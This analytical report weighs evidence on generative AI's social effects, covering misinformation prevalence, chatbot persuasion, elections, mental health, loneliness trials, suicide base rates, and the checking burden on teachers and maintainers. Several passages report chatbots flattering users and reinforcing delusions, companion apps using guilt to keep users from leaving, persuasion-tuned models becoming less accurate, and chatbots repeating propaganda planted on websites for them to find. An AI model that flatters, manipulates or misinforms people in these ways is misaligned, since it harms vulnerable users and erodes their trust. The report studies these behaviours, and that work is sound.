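If the six platforms are weighted equally, about 14% of the misleading posts in the sample involved AI, which is close to the share among fact-checks at the time. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) covers the same month as the sample, and the following month's record was 14%. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that fact-checks can be a reasonable guide to what misinformation consists of, though they don't show how much of it people see.

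SIMODS cannot yet show a trend in AI-made misinformation because its first wave, in spring 2025, did not cover AI. TikTok's overall share of misleading posts rose from about 20% to 25% by the second wave, but for the same reason nobody can tell how much AI contributed. No later wave appears to have been published.

Only 16.5% of the AI-made misleading posts had a visible label from either the platform or the person who posted them. TikTok puts its label on the video, but Meta's can be hidden in a menu and YouTube's in the description below the video. X and LinkedIn have no clear rule requiring labels.

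### Would people have seen something false anyway?

Even a perfect figure for prevalence would not be a figure for effect. For that, one has to know what people would have seen and believed without generative AI. The harm that AI adds through misinformation can be written as:

added harm = V × (h − r × h₀)

V is the number of views of AI-made misinformation, and h is the average harm per view. The replacement rate r is the share of those views that would otherwise have gone to misinformation made without AI, which has an average harm per view of h₀. If the two kinds are equally harmful and three quarters of the views are replacements, TikTok's 6% becomes a net addition of 1.5%. If all the views are replacements, AI has added no harm. But if a video of a fake doctor is twice as harmful as a written post making the same claim, AI has added harm even if every view of the video replaces a view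 of the post.

The best-known case for a high replacement rate is *Misinformation reloaded?*, a 2023 essay by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier. They argued that demand limits misinformation much more than supply does. False stories were already abundant and almost free to produce before ChatGPT, yet most people saw few of them, and a small group who sought them out saw most. Producing more does not give people more time to read them. They argued that better quality also matters little, because crude fakes already convince people who want to believe them. They doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make much difference, since there was little evidence that it persuades people.

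Much of what fact-checkers find fits this argument. About 85% of the articles in EDMO's June 2026 count had nothing to do with AI. They dealt with things like protest videos taken out of context, invented quotations and a comparison of two weather maps that climate sceptics share every summer. People who can mislead thousands with an old photograph and a new caption have little need to generate a video.

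In an experiment reported in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed people in 27 European countries eight headlines about the war in Ukraine, half written by AI and half by humans. People found the two kinds almost equally accurate and were almost equally willing to share them. On X, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that misleading posts made with AI were slightly less believable and less harmful than other misleading posts, as rated by a language model, and that 30% were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the others. But the AI-made posts were more likely to go viral.

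*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a report by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. The researchers saw little or no potential for specific consequences such as violence, financial loss or damage to health in 66 of them, and substantial potential for at least one in the other 46. The items are not a random sample, so 41% is not the share of British AI fakes that are dangerous, and the report assessed potential harm rather than actual harm. Still, a count of AI fakes is a poor measure of harm if it gives a comic fake the same weight as a fraudulent medical video.

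### Why the old limits may no longer hold

Simon and colleagues wrote before realistic AI video was cheap and before recommendation systems had much of it to show. Their argument about demand applies best to political falsehoods, which people often seek out because they already agree with them, and less well to a health video that an app plays automatically to someone who wanted a recipe.

In the SIMODS sample, health accounted for 57% of AI-made misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. One example is "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat with fake diplomas behind her, who claims that honey raises testosterone in humans. The channel had 27,800 subscribers and the video 61,700 views. In 2021, having an invented doctor present the claim in video after video would have meant hiring an actor, though anyone could have posted the claim itself.

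Producers of misinformation also have a financial motive that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Science Feedback found that about 81% of the eligible low-credibility channels it studied on YouTube appeared to earn advertising revenue, compared with 90% of credible channels. A producer who can make a hundred videos for the former price of one can wait for one to catch on. This weakens the claim that supply hardly matters but does not refute it, since the misleading AI posts in the SIMODS sample had only about 34 million of the sample's 1.9 billion views.

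Experiments on conversations with AI give more reason to worry than experiments on headlines. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when told how to argue. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect, as Simon and colleagues would have expected. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

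These results are reliable as far as they go, because participants were randomly assigned to models, but they don't show how often such conversations happen outside the experiments. Participants were paid to spend several minutes with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, and few people would choose to do that with a propagandist's chatbot at home. The effect on society depends on how many would, which the experiments were not designed to measure.

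Misinformation can also do damage by making people doubt what is true. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, only 3% of British adults found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. Many people also said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions, but reports conflict on how many. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) gives 48% of the public, while Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* gives 48% of the four fifths who were concerned, which would be 38% of the public. The question was about political misinformation in general, not just misinformation made with AI, and people are not good at judging what has changed their own trust.

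Better evidence comes from experiments by Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2024, with about 5,000 American and British participants. People believed a headline less and were less willing to share it when it was labelled as AI-generated, even if it was true or a human had written it. More labels would help viewers recognise the fake doctor, but they could also make people trust accurate material less.

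### Chatbots that correct people, and chatbots that mislead them

Generative AI can argue against falsehoods as well as produce them, and a net effect has to include both. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* on trials with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described their theory and the evidence for it in their own words. A chatbot running GPT-4 Turbo then rebutted that evidence over three rounds of conversation with some participants and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group, and the reduction was still present two months later.

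Twenty per cent is a large effect for a field where people tend to assume that facts can't change believers' minds. But it leaves most believers still inclined to believe. The result also has the same weakness as the persuasion experiments, because researchers arranged the conversations, and someone convinced that the moon landings were faked may not choose to ask a chatbot for evidence that they were real.

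Luettgau and colleagues, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in 2025 that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by about as much as searching the internet did. Voters who used chatbots would probably have searched the internet otherwise, so the chatbots added almost nothing to their knowledge. Any benefit would come from saving time or from informing people who would not have searched at all.

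Chatbots do worse on recent fakes and planted stories. When Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fabricated content then circulating online, they returned misinformation, in some cases after its fact-checkers had published a correction. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims spread by a Russian propaganda outfit. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% repeated them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them. Demos partly blames people who plant false articles on respectable-looking websites for chatbots to find when they search the web.

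These results don't contradict Costello's. Models are trained on decades of articles and books rebutting the famous conspiracy theories, whereas a story planted last week has no rebuttals yet. Demos also analysed only answers about one propaganda outfit's claims, so one in six is not the error rate of ordinary answers. Estimating whether chatbots leave people better informed overall would require a sample of the questions people actually ask, weighted by how often they ask them.

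### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) falsely announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from the race. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote. Euronews reported that during Moldova's parliamentary election a month earlier, AI bots filled comment sections with attacks on the EU and the governing pro-European party, and spoof websites imitated Western media. The governing party kept its majority.

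The election results can't show that the fakes had no effect. Connolly might have won by slightly more without the video. A fake that moves one voter in 200 could decide a close race, even though it wouldn't change who wins a landslide. The two results do rule out the greater fear that a well-timed deepfake would reliably make a candidate lose.

Campaigners also use AI openly. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative group released several AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Texas. The advertisements distorted the words and positions of the Democrat James Talarico. Political advertisers distorted their opponents' words long before they had AI, so the replacement rate is probably high here.

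The most direct evidence that AI can move voters comes from experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Before that year's national elections in Canada and Poland, they had voters talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. Among people who had favoured the other side, support shifted by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with at most about 4 in a similar American experiment in 2024. Those are large effects for a single conversation. But if one voter in 50 had such a conversation, average support across the electorate would move by only 0.2 points, and less if rival chatbots argued for the other candidate.

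## Have chatbots harmed or helped their users' mental health?

If a single conversation with a chatbot can change how people intend to vote, regular conversations might also change how a lonely or frightened person feels. Most AI use has nothing to do with feelings. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection. But a small share of so many messages can still involve many people. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports that 19.1% of American adolescents and young adults have used chatbots for emotional or psychological advice, and that almost 92% of users found it helpful. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since METR's programmers also felt that AI was helping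 them while it slowed them down.

Company figures and medical records show that some people who use chatbots are seriously unwell. To find out whether chatbots contributed to this, researchers have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, and few studies have done that.

### How many users are in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of mania (abnormally high mood and energy) or psychosis (losing touch with reality), and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares come to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added up.

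The figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. To estimate harm, OpenAI would have to know how many of these users would have been equally distressed without ChatGPT, and whether its replies left them better or worse off. Distress is common anyway. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 80,000 American students in which 11% reported that they had considered suicide in the past year.

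The count is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases. When real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as with the programs that look for machine-written posts. But the count also leaves out people who never mention their distress to ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that the 0.07% can't be divided into people with an ordinary psychotic illness and people whose delusions (fixed false beliefs) developed through conversations with AI.

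In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that its new model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because models were likely to get them wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nonetheless presented the result as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower, but OpenAI has not published it.

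OpenAI does not appear to have updated its estimates of distress since then. If the 0.15% rate still applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users of December 2026, that would be 1.8 million people a week, but both the users and the detection methods may have changed.

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. Nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. OpenAI regards this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of these teenagers might have stopped then anyway. OpenAI could easily test this by showing reminders to a random group of users and withholding them from the rest.

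On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, when the group's test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take several hours to become active, and that most of the tests had probably finished before then. Neither the usage figures nor the tests show whether teenagers' mental health got better or worse.

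### What doctors wrote down

Danish researchers searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. The most common problem was delusions, followed by suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

That is about 0.07% of the patients. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is the same, but only by coincidence, since OpenAI counted users who seemed ill and the Danish researchers counted patients whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed.

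The 38 cases are almost certainly an undercount. A case entered the study only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and staff wrote it down. If half of the affected patients mentioned it and staff recorded a third of those mentions (both invented figures), the true number would be 228. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". The number of such notes rose over time, but Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

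Better records still would not show how many patients got worse because of a chatbot. People with psychosis often relapse without one, and the notes don't show how many of the 54,000 patients used chatbots without trouble. The researchers would need to compare relapses among chatbot users with relapses among similar non-users. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

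A chatbot could plausibly make a delusion worse by agreeing with it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to flatter and agree with users is called *sycophancy*. If a user says the neighbours are sending coded messages, a sycophantic chatbot may help decode them, whereas a friend would probably express doubt. The chatbot is also available at four in the morning, when friends are asleep and someone who is becoming manic may be awake.

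*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026), a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, tried to separate the roles that AI can play. Researchers searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that conversations with AI had played a harmful part in 28 cases and that the patient's use of AI was neutral in another 17. The remaining 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of ever having talked to one. This last group calls for caution, because people who become psychotic while AI is constantly in the news may well have delusions about it even if they have never used it.

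In 64% of the 28 harmful cases, the raters concluded that AI had mainly amplified an existing problem. The study also links the cases to GPT-4o, a more sycophantic model that OpenAI released in May 2024, because most of them came after that date. This is weak evidence because about 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so most cases would have fallen in that period even at a constant monthly rate. ChatGPT was also gaining users throughout, which could have increased the number of cases.

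*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey accounts of harm, 95 of them first-hand and 90 from relatives, partners and others. The most common theme among those with delusions was a belief that the AI was conscious. Only 32% of the 185 people affected had a reported history of mental illness, but the true share may be higher, because many mental illnesses go undiagnosed for years and a partner or friend may not know about an earlier one. The survey was open only to people who believed that a chatbot had done harm, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

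### Trials that gave people a chatbot

A randomised trial can avoid most of these problems, but only if one group doesn't use a chatbot. The largest early trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, had no such group. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

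On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the change of season could explain both results. The nine conditions can be compared fairly with each other because participants were randomly assigned to them. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot ended up slightly less lonely than those with a text chatbot, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own.

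The most quoted result is that participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start. But the researchers did not assign participants to heavy or light use, so someone who had a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports a two-week experiment in which students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI did not. This suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for another person, but the comparison may not have been quite fair. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) notes that the students had briefly met their human partners in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. *A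 Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control task for three weeks and found no overall effect on their social lives.

Chatbots seem to cheer people up for a while. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, each conversation brought relief, but the effect did not build up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a model that sought a relationship with the user with versions that avoided one. People felt slightly better while talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but this advantage shrank with repetition and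 brought no lasting improvement in well-being.

The results are more encouraging for chatbots built to improve mental health. Cachia and colleagues gave a random half of 486 students an app called Flourish, whose chatbot suggests exercises such as writing down good things or paying someone a compliment. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on a waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen slightly more. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly, perhaps because few students were ill to begin with.

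Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, holds shares in it. A waiting list is also a weak control. Students with the app knew they were getting something meant to help, and the app encouraged them to see other people, which a leaflet might have done just as well.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. Symptoms such as depression and anxiety were 0.30 standard deviations lower on average in people with a chatbot than in people without one. The confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, so the average benefit could be close to nothing. The *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new trial of this kind is expected to fall, was much wider, from a large deterioration (−0.85) to a very large improvement (1.67).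 Some of the therapy chatbots tested may be good, but a person who picks one from an app store can't assume it will help.

### A trial that took AI away

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that few studies compare chatbot use with abstaining from it. Such trials are harder to run now that most interested people already have a chatbot. METR had the same difficulty with programmers who refused to work without AI. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by paying people to stop using chatbots.

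Between May and July 2026, researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the 14-day group would be less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working.

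The change in loneliness is surprising because 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT to get things done, not for company. In their written answers, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. Each of these exchanges is trivial, but a person who stops having them may talk to fewer people. About 42% of the written answers mentioned little or no change in social life.

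This is the most direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier, but it is not strong. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may want to believe it did them good. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, and Zhao and colleagues had designed the trial to detect effects about three times as large as the one they found. The final survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group. If contented people in the one-day group were more likely to lose interest and leave, those who remained would look lonelier than the full group. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but only for characteristics they had measured.

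The trial also left out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on a chatbot for comfort are probably over-represented among those who refused, and they might have become lonelier without it. Quitting AI is also not quite the same as never having used it. Someone who has relied heavily on ChatGPT since 2023 may enjoy turning to other people again for two weeks and then get used to it. However, the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended, among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

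### Lonely people and their chatbots

Most people who worry about chatbots and loneliness are thinking of *companion chatbots*, designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. These products can be hard to leave. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional appeals, such as guilt, when a user tried to end the conversation.

Surveys often find that people who use companion chatbots are lonelier than people who don't, but this could be true even if the chatbots had no effect. Suppose a town has 100 lonely people and 100 who are not lonely. Forty of the lonely people and ten of the others start using a companion, and it doesn't change how lonely any of them are. Of the 50 users, 40 (80%) are lonely, compared with 60 (40%) of the 150 non-users. A survey would find that users were twice as likely to be lonely, because lonely people were more likely to start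 using a companion.

Following the same people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of chatbots for company tended to be lonelier later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected later.

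Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, and the disagreement between the two measures is another good reason for caution. Knowing which came first also doesn't rule out a confounder. Someone whose marriage is failing may start talking to a chatbot in March and feel most alone after moving out in June. The survey would record more chatbot use followed by more loneliness, but the failing marriage would have caused both. Dunn is more confident that loneliness leads people to chatbots, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

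Researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to fictional characters, invented partners and other personas. Some of the users also donated their conversations. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but more than half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Well-being was lower among people who came for companionship and had few friends offline, and among those who often confided very personal things. Heavy use by itself was not linked to lower well-being.

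The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) overstates what this survey can show. The survey took place at one point in time, and people with few friends and painful secrets would probably have lower well-being than others even if they didn't use Character.AI.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, is more informative. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How heavily people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct link to their well-being a year later. The only link was indirect. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the end had slightly lower well-being. This indirect link was tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard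 deviation of initial use.

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots displace time with other people, because people who used chatbots more at the end of the year also spent less time with others in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show whether people saw their friends less because they were chatting or chatted more because they had lost touch with friends. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were also more likely to be among the 63% who dropped out, though the researchers corrected for this as far as their data allowed.

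The surveys and Zhao and colleagues' trial are consistent with chatbots slightly reducing contact between people. The survey results would be much the same if chatbots had no effect, so the evidence for a reduction comes mostly from the trial. The Stanford team that ran the trial also carried out the Character.AI studies, and no other group has yet repeated the trial.

### Deaths among users

The most serious claim is that chatbots have contributed to suicides. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. Character.AI has also faced lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend (*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*,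 NPR, 2026).

A court can examine the full conversations in one case and decide whether the chatbot's replies contributed to the death. Even then, it may be unclear what would have happened without the chatbot. Rottenberg might have told someone who could have intervened, or might have told nobody. Such cases, however many there are, can't by themselves show whether chatbots have increased the number of suicides, because some users would have died by suicide anyway.

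The base rate gives a rough idea of how many. The world's suicide rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Rounding this to nine and applying it to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 gives:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

That is almost 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's risk.

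Both inputs are approximate. The rate of 8.9 is *age-standardised*, meaning that statisticians have adjusted it to a standard mix of ages to compare countries. Dividing the 727,000 deaths in 2021 by a world population of about 7.9 billion gives an unadjusted rate of 9.2, so nine is a fair round figure. But ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of the world. OpenAI's version for teenagers starts at age 13, according to Fortune (2026), and young children, who very rarely die by suicide, are mostly absent, which raises the expected number. ChatGPT probably also has relatively few old users, which lowers it, because old people have high suicide rates in many countries.

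Suicide rates also differ between regions. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives the Eastern Mediterranean the lowest rate of any region, at 4.0 per 100,000, compared with 10.1 for Europe and 11.5 for Africa.

| Assumption | Expected deaths a year with no effect from AI |
|---|---|
| 800 million users, Eastern Mediterranean rate (4.0) | 32,000 |
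| 600 million users, if a quarter of the 800 million are duplicates (an invented share), world rate (8.9) | 53,000 |
| 800 million users, world rate (8.9) | 71,000 |
| 800 million users, African rate (11.5) | 92,000 |
| 1.2 billion users, as in December 2026, world rate (8.9) | 107,000 |

On any of these assumptions, tens of thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if AI played no part. A hundred well-documented cases would be about 0.14% of 72,000, so they could not show that the total had risen.

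But the same arithmetic means that a real effect could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 2%, about 1,440 more or fewer people would die each year. Either change would matter greatly, but neither would stand out in the world total of suicides, which rose by 24,000 between 2019 and 2021 even as the age-standardised rate fell slightly. The base rate therefore doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, just as the individual cases don't show that they have caused a wave of suicides.

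Suicide statistics, which might reveal a large effect, are also published late. In August 2026, the key global estimates on WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* page were still for 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. As of May 2026, the national figures in Our World in Data's *Reported suicide rates* (2026) ended in 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. Even up-to-date figures would not be enough on their own to show chatbots' effect, because they don't record whether the people who died had used one.

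### Small benefits and rare, severe harms

Some people report that a chatbot saved their life. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, credited it with helping to prevent their suicide. These reports have the same weakness as the reports of harm. The users can't know what they would have done without Replika, and some people it failed to help may have died before they could be surveyed. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss these users' reports while believing families who blame a chatbot.

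Trials that find a slight benefit and psychiatrists who report a serious danger can both be right. Suppose that, among a million users, a chatbot makes 100,000 people feel a little less lonely and pushes ten into a severe crisis. A trial with 600 participants might detect the small benefit, but it would have only about a 0.6% chance of including any of the ten. Psychiatrists would meet some of the ten but would have no reason to meet the 100,000. In practice, trials may be even less likely to find severe harm, because researchers often exclude people who are already ill.

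The average effects that researchers have measured are small and mixed. Giving up AI for two weeks made people slightly less lonely but did not noticeably change their mood, while apps designed for mental health helped a little on average. Some Danish and American psychiatrists believe that chatbots have made some of their patients' delusions worse, and these findings don't contradict them. Their belief is plausible because some models readily agree with users, but nobody knows how many people this has happened to.

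Østergaard advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. That is sensible even without proof, since these patients risk more harm than most users. But at Vanderbilt, 61% of the patients whom AI conversations seemed to have harmed were having their first psychotic episode, so many of them would have had no diagnosis and would not have known the advice applied to them.

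## Who gets the benefits, who bears the harms, and which of them get counted?

Psychiatrists see some of the people a chatbot may have harmed, but nobody keeps a record of the people it made slightly less lonely. Large gains and losses usually leave a record, such as a police report or company accounts, but a gain or loss of five minutes rarely does, even if it happens to millions of people.

Critics and defenders of generative AI can each argue that the effects they emphasize are undercounted, and each side is right about some of them. Critics can point out that the benefits go largely to companies and a few heavy users, who can cite sales, valuations and hours saved, while the harms fall in small amounts on people who keep no record of them. Defenders can reply that more than a billion people save time and get free answers without ever reporting it, while the worst harms fall on a much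 smaller number of victims, whose cases reach the police and the news.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups organise and make themselves heard while others don't. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake, because everyone in the large group can leave the campaigning to someone else. A policy might, for example, give five companies $100 million each and cost ten million people $60 each. The public would lose $100 million more than the companies gained. But each company would have good reason to hire a lobbyist, and hardly anyone would give up a weekend to protest over $60.

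Olson's argument can't show whether AI's total benefits or total harms are larger. It also applies to small benefits, since a person who saves ten minutes a week by using a chatbot won't campaign for chatbots either. But the powerful company that sells the chatbot profits from publicising what its users gain, whereas people who suffer small harms seldom have such an ally.

### Extra checking

Much of the burden on other people is the work of checking. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 71% of teachers said that students' use of AI gave them the extra burden of working out whether work was the student's own, according to Education Week (2025). Kenney reports in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* that 76% of UK secondary teachers thought they had graded AI-generated work in the past year.

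Some harms are harder to foresee. Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) describes a California teacher named Naber, who for years gave extra credit to students who sent a photograph from a beach clean-up. Then Naber's son showed how easily AI could fake a picture of the registration table, and Naber stopped offering the credit. If fewer students clean beaches as a result, statistics on AI's effects are unlikely to include that harm.

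Researchers do similar unpaid checking in *peer review*, when they assess one another's papers before publication. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 papers submitted to the management journal *Organization Science*. The journal received 42% more papers from January 2024 to November 2025 than in the same months two years earlier. The number with little or no AI text fell, according to a program that detects AI writing, so papers with more AI text accounted for the whole increase. The journal rejects nearly all the papers that AI mostly wrote, but an editor still has to look at each one.

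This doesn't prove that AI caused the whole increase. The detector only estimates how authors wrote a paper, and some may have used a chatbot to write papers they would have submitted anyway. False alarms are an unlikely explanation, though, because the detector flagged a low and steady share of papers in the two years before ChatGPT's release.

Other editors are less sure of the cause. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion, one editor described inviting about five people to get two reviews. Another had seen more incoherent papers but couldn't tell whether AI was the cause. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that submissions to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Many of those papers probably reflect growing interest in AI as a subject rather than the use of AI to write.

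The panel pointed out that AI may also help authors who struggle with English. But at *Organization Science*, teams from institutions outside English-speaking countries were among the most likely to write with AI. Gartenberg and colleagues found that using AI did not help these teams in review and may have hurt them.

For some volunteers, the extra work is large. A popular open-source project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some projects now receive hundreds at once. If each report takes two to eight hours to check, 200 would take one person 10 to 40 working weeks. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after a flood of submissions.

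Evidence on ordinary code changes is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) estimates that, at one company, changes written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, even after adjustment for their larger size. Those changes may also have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments than changes by people. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), bot-written changes were still accepted at a rate about a fifth below the baseline, even after an AI reviewer had reviewed them.

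By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that open-source changes made by AI alone took about as long to be accepted as others. Of the accepted changes that a person and an AI made together, 79% received no outside review or comment. This may mean the changes were good, or that nobody checked them. If nobody did, the harm may appear later as faults in the software.

### Shared knowledge and higher prices

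A programmer who asks a chatbot for help gets an answer that nobody else can read. If they had asked on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, thousands of people might later have found the reply. Participation in Stack Overflow and Wikipedia has declined since generative AI became widely available, according to research cited in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026). Reddit, which people use more for conversation, has had no comparable decline, so a general loss of interest in online communities probably doesn't explain the drop.

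The number of missing posts is a poor measure of the loss. Readers have lost little if most of those posts would have repeated questions the site had already answered, but both readers and future AI models will lack useful information if the posts would have included the first reports of new problems. The people who would have benefited can't complain, because they don't know which answers are missing.

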